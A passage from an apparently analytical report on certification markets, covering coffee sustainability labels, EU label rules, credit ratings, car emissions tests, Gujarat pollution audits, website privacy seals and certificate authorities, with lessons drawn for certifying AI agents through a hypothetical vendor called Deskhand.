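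Some farmers may still benefit from this arrangement, because a company scheme comes with a likely buyer and an independent certificate doesn't guarantee one. Only about 51% of certified coffee was sold as certified in 2023. The rest was sold as ordinary coffee, and farmers earned no premium for the certificate. Buyer-owned schemes can also treat suppliers quite differently. Dietz and colleagues classify Nespresso as a scheme with high premiums and investment per farmer, and Starbucks as one with low premiums and investment.

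Outsiders can't easily tell how well each company pays. *Inside the 2026 Coffee Barometer, Part 2* (Brown, 2026) describes opaque pricing and missing commercial disclosures. A roaster can publish the share of its coffee that meets its own standard without publishing what farmers received.

Buyers can also undermine strict standards by rewarding bean quality instead. Several Rainforest Alliance and 4C groups in the Latin American survey left those programs. Farmers in such groups may find that they can get similar terms for good beans without following the sustainability rules, which gives them little reason to keep paying for compliance.

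### Fair Trade USA leaves, and UTZ merges

Fair Trade USA was the American member of the international Fairtrade system until the end of 2011, when it left in a dispute over who could sell Fairtrade coffee. The system accepted plantations for crops such as bananas and tea, but reserved coffee for cooperatives of small farmers. Fair Trade USA wanted to include large coffee estates and small farmers outside cooperatives. It argued that this would help hired workers and farmers whom the system left out. Cooperatives feared having to compete with estates for the same buyers, under labels that shoppers would think were the same.

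Fair Trade USA loosened its eligibility rule but kept a minimum price and a premium, and it later scored among the strictest schemes in the coffee index. A cooperative could still lose sales because of the change, even if the requirements for its own farms stayed the same. Fair Trade USA continued to accept certificates from the international system, so existing cooperatives did not need a second audit. The international system set up its own American organization, so US shoppers then saw two fair trade labels.

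UTZ and Rainforest Alliance merged in January 2018. Their certificates overlapped, and farms that held both had to prepare for two sets of audits. The merged organization kept the Rainforest Alliance name, published a common standard in 2020 and began auditing farms against it in 2021.

The new standard did not adopt the stricter rule on every subject. It required buyers to pay farmers a cash premium above the market price, but for coffee it left the amount to negotiation, so a powerful buyer could comply by paying very little extra. On child labor, it replaced a ban with a duty to look for cases and remedy them. Critics can call that a retreat, but supporters answer that farms have a reason to hide children from the auditor if breaking a ban automatically loses them the certificate.

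The merger probably lowered costs for farms that had held both certificates, since they could save an audit. It probably raised costs, at least temporarily, for farms that had held only one, since they had to learn new rules and keep new records without saving an audit. Deskhand would be in the same position as the second group if two agent standards merged after it had paid for only one of them.

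### Benchmarking and the missing floor

In benchmarking, an umbrella body declares separate schemes equivalent. The Global Coffee Platform does this for coffee. It grew out of 4C, and its members include roasters, traders and producers. It recognizes schemes that meet its reference code of basic practices, much as PEFC endorses national forest schemes. Roasters can then report coffee bought through any recognized scheme as sustainable. This resembles a crosswalk between AI standards, except that the umbrella body also judges whether the schemes are equivalent.

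The verdict can keep out very weak schemes, but a roaster gets no extra credit in the headline figure for choosing a stricter scheme among those that pass. A roaster that buys 70% of its coffee through Fairtrade and switches that share to a cheaper recognized scheme with no minimum price still reports 70%. Because the requirements differ so much, Dietz and colleagues recommend that roasters commit to particular standards.

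Buyers also don't have to choose recognized coffee. *GCP Reports Drop in Sustainable Purchasing Among Large Green Coffee Buyers* (Brown, 2026) reports that the share of coffee 14 large roasters and retailers bought through recognized programs fell to 69.3% in 2025. The benchmark sets a minimum for counting coffee as sustainable, but the roughly 30% of these companies' purchases that fell outside it still reached the market.

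Company programs make the totals harder to interpret. Luna and Trottier-Michaud found that the share of the large roasters' coffee covered by either an independent standard or a company program rose from 39% in 2020 to 62.7% in 2024. Part of that rise came from company programs, and the companies mostly report their own figures, using different definitions of responsible sourcing.

### What European law now requires of a label

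Since September 27, 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024) has banned showing consumers a sustainability label unless it comes from a public authority or is based on a certification scheme. Cooley's *Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive* (2026) lists Fairtrade and FSC among the labels covered. The European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier* notes that almost half of the 230 ecolabels available in the EU had very weak verification or none.

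Under the directive's definition, a certification scheme must have public terms and be open on fair terms to every trader willing and able to comply. Its owner must consult experts and stakeholders about the requirements. The scheme must have a procedure for violations that includes suspending or withdrawing the label. A competent third party, independent of both the owner and the trader, must monitor compliance.

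The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026), a preliminary, nonbinding reading of the rules, says that a seller can still display a label from its own scheme if the scheme meets the other conditions. A roaster would have to let rivals use its label on fair terms and leave the monitoring to a separate legal entity. It could avoid both duties by using the scheme only for internal purchasing and putting no label on the packet, but the EU's general rules on misleading claims would still apply.

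These conditions are a legal minimum for how a scheme is run, and they include almost nothing about how strict its requirements must be. The European Commission confirms that each scheme sets its own requirements. A label could therefore require very little of coffee farmers and still be legal, as long as its owner consulted people, published the rules and hired an independent monitor. The law also doesn't specify who pays the monitor.

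The directive covers only what businesses tell consumers, so it wouldn't apply to a safety certificate that Deskhand shows a retail chain. If lawmakers applied its conditions to agent certificates, a sponsor that tests the agents it certifies might have to hand the testing to a separate company, but it could still decide how hard the tests should be.

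## Inspectors who compete for clients: credit ratings, car emissions and factory audits

Like Deskhand, companies that want a sustainability label or a SOC 2 security audit can choose and pay their own inspector, who may lose the client by refusing approval too often. In forestry and coffee, the effects of this conflict of interest are hard to separate from those of sponsors changing their own rules. They are easier to see in bond ratings, car emissions tests and factory pollution audits, where the rating scale or legal limit stayed much the same while the inspectors' incentives varied.

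### Bond ratings as Fitch grew

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale from AAA down to D. Investors used to pay for ratings. In the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made ratings easy to share, the agencies began charging the companies that issue bonds. A high rating lowers a company's interest costs, and many pension funds and insurers are allowed to buy only bonds rated BBB− or better, known as investment grade. Companies therefore prefer an agency that rates generously.

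Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the credit rating business until a third agency, Fitch, expanded through mergers in 1997 and 2000. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) asked whether the two older agencies rated companies differently in industries where Fitch had grown more. Fitch's average share of ratings in real estate rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but in utilities only from 29% to 34%.

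The older agencies became more generous. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, their ratings were higher by the equivalent of moving one company in five up a step, for example from A− to A. After controlling for each company's finances and permanent characteristics, the difference was equivalent to moving about one company in nine. The effect was larger for companies with a lot of debt, which care more about their ratings.

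Ratings were also less informative where Fitch had a larger market share, so investors could not fully correct for inflated ratings by discounting them. In industries where Fitch had a 13% share, companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those rated investment grade. Where Fitch had 31%, they were only 2.2 times as likely. These ratios are imprecise because the analysis included fewer than 200 defaults. In a separate test, the link between ratings and the interest rates investors demanded was about a third weaker at the higher Fitch share than at the lower one.

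Forum shopping can't easily explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable US corporate bonds, whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer could add a Fitch rating but couldn't drop the other two. Another possibility is that Fitch grew fastest in unusual industries. Becker and Milbourn found that its share was unrelated to borrowing or profits, and that accounting data predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong. But Fitch's share wasn't randomly assigned across industries, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) re-examined the result for that reason. The original study is suggestive evidence of causation, and it doesn't cover the mortgage securities at the center of the 2008 financial crisis.

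Similar worries persist about newer agencies. *Insurers and private credit* (Gilmore, 2025) describes critics who fear that small agencies understate the risk of the private loans insurers have been buying.

### Car owners who shop for a pass

Many US states must test cars for excess pollution. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, counted 27 states that left the tests to competing private firms and 11 that ran their own stations. New York uses private garages and fixes the test price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere at the time of the main study. With the price fixed, a garage can still attract customers by passing more cars. Garages earn far more from a regular customer's repairs than from the test fee, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year.

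*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 New York stations from 2007 to 2010. With adjustments for the cars' make, model, age and mileage, each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points on average. Because 93% of cars passed anyway, that is roughly one in every 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first competitor raised the pass rate by about three times this average, and the rate kept rising up to about the sixth competitor.

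Several details suggest that the higher pass rate reflects cheating, though the rate alone doesn't prove it. Stations that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't pass more of them when other stations were nearby. Owners of luxury cars, who were less likely to switch garages, also got no extra leniency.

Mechanics can cheat by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets a set of indicators that come back only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two of these indicators unset and newer cars with only one, so cheating was easier on the older cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, a difference that would be hard to explain if competing garages had simply been better at repairs.

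Newly opened stations responded to nearby competitors about four times as strongly as established ones. New stations with no competitors nearby were stricter than average. A reputation for leniency seems to have helped new stations enter crowded markets. The same could happen in agent auditing, where many firms are looking for their first clients.

Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a competitor within 0.2 miles. They didn't observe the cheating, and they acknowledge that their results can't definitively establish cause because garages choose where to open. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, by Barahona, Montero and Skorin, found supporting evidence in Chile, where misreporting began as soon as inspectors faced competition. Giving each local market to a single inspector lowered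 approval rates and emissions without making the service worse. Firms could still compete beforehand for the right to serve a market.

### An experiment with factory auditors

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to hire outside auditors to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its license for false reports.

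Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories around two cities (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). About half the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

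The researchers also rechecked some factories that had stayed in the old system, to find out how honestly auditors reported under it. Auditors had reported 93% of these factories within the legal limit for fine particles, an air pollutant, but the rechecks found 59% over it. Most of the reported readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and caused no trouble. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

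The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest firms volunteering for the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, average factory pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the cuts came mainly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the greatest threat of penalties from the regulator. A few extreme readings account for part of the average reduction, which shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

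This study provides the strongest evidence of the four because it assigned factories to the new system at random. However, the state's regulator was willing to act, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the factories that later filed audits. More honest reports might have changed little under a regulator that ignored them.

### When a new agency was stricter

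Rating agencies also grade insurance companies on how likely they are to be able to pay claims. A.M. Best had this market almost to itself for decades before S&P entered in the late 1980s. S&P had full ratings on 25 property and liability insurers in 1992 and more than 250 by the end of the decade. *Information Effect of Entry Into Credit Ratings Market* (Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips, 2012) used public financial data to estimate each insurer's chance of failing within a year, then compared the two agencies' grades. S&P required stronger finances for a similar grade than A.M. Best did. The insurers that bought a second rating from S&P also tended to be financially stronger than others with the same A.M. Best grade.

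Suppose three insurers all have an A from A.M. Best, but their yearly chances of failing are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000 (invented numbers). Customers can't tell them apart, so they assume each has a 2 in 1,000 chance of failing. The safest insurer would pay for a stricter rating to set it apart. A new agency with lenient standards would have nothing to sell it, since it already has an A. In Doherty and colleagues' model, a new agency therefore sets stricter standards than the older one and targets the best companies within each of the older agency's grades. The researchers also found that A.M. Best responded to S&P's arrival by disclosing more information.

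The number of competitors doesn't fully explain why the insurance market differed from the bond market. S&P was the second agency to rate insurers and Fitch was the third major agency to rate bonds, but inspectors in Chile began misreporting as soon as they had any competition. Nor does it explain the difference that S&P's ratings added to existing ones instead of replacing them, since Fitch's did too.

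A more convincing explanation is that insurers and bond issuers sought additional ratings for different purposes. Companies that buy insurance lose money if their insurer collapses, and brokers often refuse to recommend an insurer that A.M. Best rates below A−. A strong insurer could therefore expect these customers to notice and reward a good grade from a stricter agency. In the bond market, many rules depend only on whether a rating meets a threshold. From 2005, for example, a widely used bond index classified a bond by the middle of its three ratings, so a favorable third rating could move a bond up from junk to investment grade. A company near that threshold had little reason to seek a stricter rating.

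The studies also measured different things. Becker and Milbourn looked at how the established agencies changed, while Doherty and colleagues mainly compared the newcomer's standards with the incumbent's. S&P was already well known from another market when it entered, an advantage that an unknown certifier of AI agents wouldn't have. The insurance result may apply mainly to business customers, because state guarantee funds protect people with car or home insurance, making them less concerned about ratings.

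Responses to competition can differ even within one industry. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which examined ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seemed relatively lenient. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings.

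### Whether reputation keeps inspectors honest

Rating agencies have long argued that their need for a good reputation deters them from selling high ratings. A Moody's executive vice president called the agency's track record "our bread and butter" in 1995. An agency that inflates a rating earns a fee now but may lose years of business if investors find out.

The argument depends on how much future business an agency could lose. Suppose that an agency could earn an extra $100,000 by rating a client generously, and that investors would find out 5% of the time. If exposure would cost the agency $3 million in future profit, the expected loss is $150,000, which is more than the agency would gain. If a new competitor halves that future profit, the expected loss falls to $75,000, and the generous rating becomes profitable. Becker and Milbourn think this reasoning best explains their findings. It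 also explains why slow feedback is a problem, since agencies rate many bonds 10 or 20 years before they mature.

Competition can also give inspectors more reason to protect their reputations, because customers who catch one cheating can switch to a rival, which they couldn't do if it had a monopoly. This effect depends on whose good opinion the inspector needs.

| Inspection | Who relies on the result | Who bears the harm of a false pass | When a mistake comes to light |
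|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond ratings | Investors and financial regulators | Mostly investors | Often years later, in a default |
| Car emissions tests | The state | People who breathe the exhaust | Rarely, unless the state investigates |
| Gujarat factory audits | The regulator | People living nearby | Rarely, before the rechecks |
| Insurers' ratings | Brokers and policyholders | Policyholders and guarantee funds | When an insurer can't pay |

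Garages and factory auditors attracted customers through a reputation for leniency. Drivers came back to garages that passed their cars, and factories could hire auditors known for reporting convenient numbers. Gujarat's regulator knew that the reports were unreliable and mostly reviewed them as a formality, but it didn't choose the auditors. So the argument that reputation keeps inspectors honest fails in both cases.

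Competition works better in insurance, where the people relying on a rating could steer business toward insurers with credible ones. *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (Basten and Kartasheva, 2025) found that A.M. Best's standards for insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes were stricter than US regulators' capital rules. Its ratings gave insurers an incentive to manage that risk better. Competition also seems to have helped among stock analysts, according to work by Hong and Kacperczyk cited by Becker and Milbourn. Investors pay those analysts indirectly, and many of the analysts' predictions prove right or wrong within months.

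Duflo and colleagues cite a more direct comparison by Strobl and Xia, who studied the ratings that two agencies gave the same companies. Investors paid one agency and bond issuers paid the other. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

A retailer using Deskhand's agent would probably soon notice if the agent sent refunds to thieves, but it might never trace a leak of shoppers' addresses to the agent. So an auditor's concern for its reputation might protect the retailer's money better than its customers' privacy.

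### What each part of the Gujarat remedy contributed

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditor, how the auditor was paid and whether anyone repeated the work. The researchers introduced all three changes at once because they had too few factories to test each one separately. Together the changes reduced false reports by 80%, but the experiment doesn't show how much any one of them would have achieved alone.

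Random assignment stopped factories from hiring more agreeable auditors, but its separate effect in Gujarat is unknown. The nearest evidence is from Chile, where approvals fell in markets with only one inspector, where drivers also couldn't shop around. But a local monopoly differs from random assignment because a sole inspector doesn't depend on anyone to send the next client, while a randomly assigned auditor does. Gujarat already limited how long a factory could keep the same auditor, but this was evidently not enough because the factory still picked the replacement.

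Payment changed in three ways at once. The fee came from a pool instead of the factory, didn't depend on the result, and covered the cost of real measurements. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. More money alone is an unlikely explanation, since the same firms reported differently in the two groups of factories. New York's fixed prices also show that stopping price competition isn't enough while customers can still choose their inspector.

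The evidence for the accuracy bonus is better because the bonus started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system just as the bonus began. The comparison was not randomized, and attributing the jump to the bonus requires assuming that nothing else changed at that moment. The researchers had also shown auditors how their first-year readings scored under the bonus formula, so some of the jump may have come from auditors learning how closely they were being checked.

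**Rechecking** by itself has only tentative evidence behind it. Late in the experiment, audit firms that had recently had a client rechecked became more accurate at factories still under the old system, perhaps because they realized that rechecks could happen there too. The effect didn't appear at factories in the new system, where auditors already expected rechecks. In 2010, New York made nearly 7,000 open and undercover checks of emissions stations, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Bennett and colleagues still found leniency where stations competed, so checks may reduce the problem without ending it if customers can choose the inspector.

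Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without rechecks, an assigned auditor could take a bribe on top of the higher fee. If factories could still choose their auditors, they would keep hiring lenient ones despite occasional rechecks. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover laboratory costs would have reason to invent readings.

The sponsor of an agent standard could copy much of this by collecting Deskhand's fee, assigning an auditor at random and having another firm repeat a fifth of the tests. Deskhand would probably pay more, since the fee in the Gujarat treatment group was nearly twice the going rate, before the cost of rechecking. Unlike the Gujarat factories, which couldn't choose another regulator, Deskhand can choose another standard, so a sponsor that adopted the whole remedy could lose clients to one that still let vendors pick their own auditors.

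## Website privacy seals and encryption certificates

Deskhand can leave a strict sponsor because its agent works just as well with a less demanding certificate, or with none. Website privacy seals had the same weakness. A seal was a logo that represented a site's promise about how it treated personal data, but a site with a nearly worthless seal worked as well as any other. Encryption certificates, which let a browser confirm that it has reached the real website, developed differently because browser makers can block any site whose certificate comes from an issuer they don't trust.

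### How the seals worked

The best-known seals came from TRUSTe and BBBOnline. TRUSTe began as a nonprofit, and BBBOnline was a program of the Better Business Bureau, a US network of local business associations. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) endorsed such programs as an alternative to comprehensive privacy regulation. Websites usually displayed the seal where they asked visitors to register or pay.

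*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) lists fees of up to $7,999 a year at TRUSTe and $7,000 at BBBOnline. The websites paid these fees, so both programs had the usual conflict of interest of inspectors hired by the businesses they inspect.

BBBOnline vetted applicants more closely than TRUSTe did. A site had to join its local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and follow about three dozen privacy rules. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and at first it required only that a site have a privacy policy. It later added requirements, but some repeated existing legal duties, such as the federal rule that marketing emails must let people unsubscribe.

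TRUSTe also rarely punished anyone. It revoked two certificates in its first ten years. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 on and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In 2004 it investigated complaints about Gratis Internet and cleared the company. New York's attorney general later found that Gratis had sold the names, addresses and phone numbers of 7.2 million users, although its privacy policy had promised not to.

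### Whether sites with seals were safer

A lenient seal can mislead shoppers. If dishonest sites gain more from looking trustworthy than honest sites do, and can get the seal just as easily, they will be the most eager to apply, which economists call adverse selection.

Edelman tested for it on about half a million popular websites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company that warned people about unsafe sites. He sat on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software entered a different email address in every sign-up form it found, so it could trace spam to the site responsible. It installed the programs that sites offered, each on a separate virtual computer, and scanned for spyware. SiteAdvisor also checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman counted a site as untrustworthy if it failed SiteAdvisor's tests.

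| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| BBBOnline privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a shopper's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. In these data, about 17 in 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in 10,000 untrustworthy sites. A shopper who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it less after seeing the seal.

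The result for TRUSTe held after Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type. It also held when he looked only at sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests. The result for BBBOnline is much less certain. Three of its 287 members failed, compared with about 7 expected at the rate for sites without a seal, and the difference was not statistically significant. Edelman writes that BBBOnline's advantage held among the more complex sites, but the coefficient in his table has the opposite sign.

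TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and tended to err toward calling sites untrustworthy. It also said that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its program, and that a database error had put a third on its member list. The objection about privacy has some merit, since a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But shoppers probably took the seal as a sign of general good conduct, and SiteAdvisor's tests came closer to measuring that.

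The membership also got worse over time, even though TRUSTe's written requirements had grown since its early days. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members two years later and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had no old test results, so he assumed that sites that behaved badly when SiteAdvisor tested them had always done so.

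If shoppers had understood all this, they would have ignored the seal, and websites would have stopped paying for it. Edelman suggests that some shoppers were naive and others learned slowly, judging the seal by early members such as Microsoft. Less reputable members that joined later could profit from that reputation for years.

BBBOnline's stricter privacy program had a backlog of applications and reported issuing only 631 seals before it closed to new applicants. The Better Business Bureau's general reliability seal involved less scrutiny and had about 50,000 members, which were somewhat less trustworthy than the sites with its privacy seal. The study doesn't show that sites left BBBOnline for TRUSTe, but few sites were willing to go through a careful review when shoppers couldn't tell the seals apart.

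In November 2014, the FTC took action against TRUSTe, alleging that between 2006 and January 2013 it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe, a for-profit company since 2008, had failed to make its clients stop describing it as a nonprofit. TRUSTe settled for $200,000, which is less than $200 per skipped review. The FTC (2015) made the order final the following March. The order forbids TRUSTe to misrepresent its reviews but sets no standard for how strict they must be. The FTC's case rested on deception, and a seal program that never promised annual reviews would deceive no one by skipping them.

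### What a certificate authority checks

Encrypting a connection to a bank's website doesn't protect the customer if an attacker is impersonating the bank's site. A certificate guards against this by tying the website's name to a cryptographic key that only the site's owner should be able to use.

Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates. An authority checks that the applicant controls the domain name, for example by asking it to post a code at a particular address on the site, and then signs the certificate with its own private key. Each browser has a list of authorities that its maker trusts, and accepts a certificate if the signatures on it lead back to one of them. A fraudulent shop can get a valid basic certificate for its own domain name, because the authority doesn't check whether the site is honest.

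The website's owner chooses and pays the certificate authority, while visitors rely on its checks. Certificates from careful and careless authorities produce the same encrypted connection, so the owner has little reason to pay more or wait longer for a careful one. Until the early 2020s, many browsers displayed a green shield for sites that met stricter "extended validation" rules, according to *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026). Without that visible sign of thorough checks, authorities compete mainly on price, speed and service, and some large ones charge nothing.

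Choosing a careful authority doesn't protect a site owner from careless ones. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) notes that an authority can issue a certificate for any website, including one that has never been its customer. An attacker who wants to impersonate a bank can therefore look for the most careless authority on the browsers' lists. Because the weakest authority sets the level of security for every site, strict authorities can't make up for lenient ones, as the strict vendors partly did in the earlier example of 100 agent vendors.

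### Baseline rules and public logs

Certificate authorities and browser makers write common rules through the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary association. A change to the rules needs two-thirds of the votes cast by authorities and a majority of those cast by browser makers and similar companies. The resulting Baseline Requirements include rules on how authorities check names, how long a certificate may last and when an authority must revoke one within 24 hours.

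The forum's rules are effective because browser makers require authorities to follow them to stay on their lists. In December 2015, Symantec told Google that one of its root certificates (the top-level certificates on those lists) would no longer comply. *Proactive measures in digital certificate security* (Sleevi, 2015) announced that Chrome, Android and Google's other products would stop trusting that certificate within weeks.

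Browser makers also made authorities record their certificates in public logs. Authorities can't get around this because browsers ignore any certificate that lacks a log's signed receipt, as the web engineer Jxck (2026) explains in *eMudhra のインシデントは Web にとって何を意味するのか*. Somebody who obtains a false certificate for google.com has to log it for it to work, and Google will then see it and can have it revoked. Site owners no longer have to wait for an auditor to discover that an authority has issued a certificate in their name.

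### Three authorities that browsers removed

Symantec owned several well-known certificate brands, including VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust. In March 2017, after a two-month investigation, Google's Chrome team concluded that Symantec had improperly issued at least 30,000 certificates, according to CircleID's *Google to distrust Symantec issued certificates amid misuse* (2017). Symantec strongly objected. According to CIO Dive, Google mainly complained that Symantec had let other organizations issue certificates without supervising them properly.

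Google phased out Chrome's trust in Symantec certificates. Google's *Distrust of the Symantec PKI* (2018) warned site owners that Chrome 66 would reject Symantec certificates issued before June 2016 and that Chrome 70 would reject the rest. Symantec had already sold its certificate business to DigiCert, another certificate authority, when Google published the final plan in September 2017, according to The SSL Store's *Official* (2017).

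Entrust lost Chrome's trust without any such count of bad certificates. *Upcoming change for Entrust CAs included in the Chrome Root Store* (Dickson, 2024) listed nine grounds on June 27, 2024. Entrust had broken the baseline rules, in some cases willfully, reported incidents late and incompletely, and failed to keep promises to improve over more than six years. Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates that November, and anyone visiting a site that used one would see a full-page warning. Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* quotes Entrust's chief executive telling customers that the events had "no security implications." Both accounts could be true, because Google was punishing poor compliance before anyone had shown that the poor compliance had harmed a user.

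Certificate authorities had repeatedly dodged earlier deadlines by backdating certificates, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC022v2* (2019). Chrome closed this loophole for the Entrust cutoff by ignoring the date on the certificate and using the timestamp from the public log, which Entrust couldn't backdate on its own.

eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, was removed much faster. On October 17, 2026, a researcher reported that eight of its private keys were easy to guess. Such keys are normally about 77 digits long, but these were all numbers below 256, and one was 4. Anyone could have used them to impersonate any website. *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026) reports that Chrome and Firefox blocked the affected certificates within hours, Apple and Microsoft followed within days, and the company's shares fell 40% in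 two days. On October 22, eMudhra announced that it would leave the certificate business. Its chairman blamed compliance costs, competition from free certificates and disproportionate attention on social media.

Chrome still trusted one other eMudhra root. It stopped accepting new certificates under that root in mid-November because eMudhra hadn't convincingly shown that its other keys were safe, according to the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026).

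Greig (2026), in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*, reports that the weak keys went unnoticed for 18 months and passed two independent audits. What happened to Symantec and Entrust evidently did not make eMudhra careful enough to check its own keys.

### How certificates came to expire sooner

An authority's mistake can do harm for as long as the certificate remains valid. In 2019 a certificate could last 825 days, and an authority could issue it based on a check that was up to 825 days old. A bad check could therefore do harm for about four and a half years.

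That year Google proposed to cut both periods to about 13 months. All seven browser makers and similar companies that voted supported the plan, but the authorities rejected it by 20 votes to 11. *Ballot SC22* (Bailey, 2019), which explains Entrust's vote against the plan, cites surveys by three authorities in which 82% of 3,850 customers were opposed. Many customers replaced certificates by hand, so shorter lifetimes meant more work for them.

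In February 2020, Apple announced that its Safari browser would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days, starting that September. *One Year Public Trust SSL Certificates* (Coclin, 2020), written for DigiCert, observes that Apple acted unilaterally after the forum had voted down such a limit. Certificate authorities had to comply, since few site owners would buy a certificate that didn't work on an iPhone.

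| Certificates issued from | Longest lifetime allowed | How the limit came about |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2018 | 825 days | Forum vote |
| September 2020 | 398 days | Apple's decision, after authorities had voted no |
| March 2026 | 200 days | Forum vote in 2025 |
| March 2027 | 100 days | Same vote |
| March 2029 | 47 days | Same vote |

According to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 authorities voted for the new schedule, none voted against it and five abstained. At least six of those in favor, including GoDaddy and GlobalSign, had voted no in 2019. Better tools for replacing certificates automatically probably helped, but the authorities also knew by then that a browser maker could impose the change anyway. By 2029 authorities will have to recheck each name every 10 days, so a bad check can cause trouble for at most 57 days.

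Standards became stricter here, but competition among the certificate authorities didn't cause it. When they had a choice in 2019, most of them sided with their customers.

### What browser makers had that shoppers lacked

Certificates are public and software can read them, so browser makers can easily detect many violations, and researchers can examine an authority's work without its permission. The security researcher Scott Helme recovered all eight of eMudhra's keys on a laptop in less than a second, and Otto reports that an AI agent later did the same from a single prompt. A shopper had no comparable way to find out that Gratis Internet was selling customer records.

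Easy detection did not guarantee enforcement, however. SiteAdvisor's automated tests found many misbehaving sites with TRUSTe seals, but the sites kept their seals because nobody with power over TRUSTe acted on the results.

Browser makers have that power. *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* points out that their market shares are large enough that an authority must comply with their rules or lose many of its customers. The threat of removal is credible because browser makers can carry it out with fairly little disruption. A site owner can buy a certificate from another authority, and Chrome kept accepting existing Entrust certificates until they expired. Shorter certificate lifetimes will make removal easier still, since old certificates will expire within weeks. If there had been only two authorities, or if switching had taken months, browser makers might have had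 to tolerate much more rule-breaking.

Browser makers also have a commercial interest in security. They earn money mainly from advertising, devices and software, and would lose users if people couldn't safely bank or shop online. Google is itself a target, since a false certificate for google.com would let an attacker read its users' traffic. TRUSTe, by contrast, earned its income from the sites it certified.

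These interests don't always make browser makers strict. A browser that blocks too many sites annoys its users, who can switch to another. Helme recounts in *Ballot SC22* that browser makers split two to two, with Apple abstaining, in a still earlier vote on shorter certificate lifetimes.

Certificates were also easier to check than privacy practices, because software can determine definitively whether a key is too short or a certificate lasts too long. Whether a company treats personal data properly often depends on what happens inside the company. AI agents raise both kinds of question. Software can check that Deskhand's agent keeps a signed record of each refund, but somebody has to judge whether the customer deserved the money.

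### The objection that a few firms hold too much power

The same facts worry critics of the system. The authorities voted against the change in 2019, and Apple made it anyway. Bailey complained that browser supporters had dismissed and even ridiculed site owners' comments, and asked for a committee that would include site owners. According to AppViewX's *CA/Browser Forum and 47 Days*, the Taiwanese authority TWCA, which abstained in 2025, warned that sites unable to automate might give up encryption. Site owners bear these burdens, but neither they nor their visitors have a vote in the forum.

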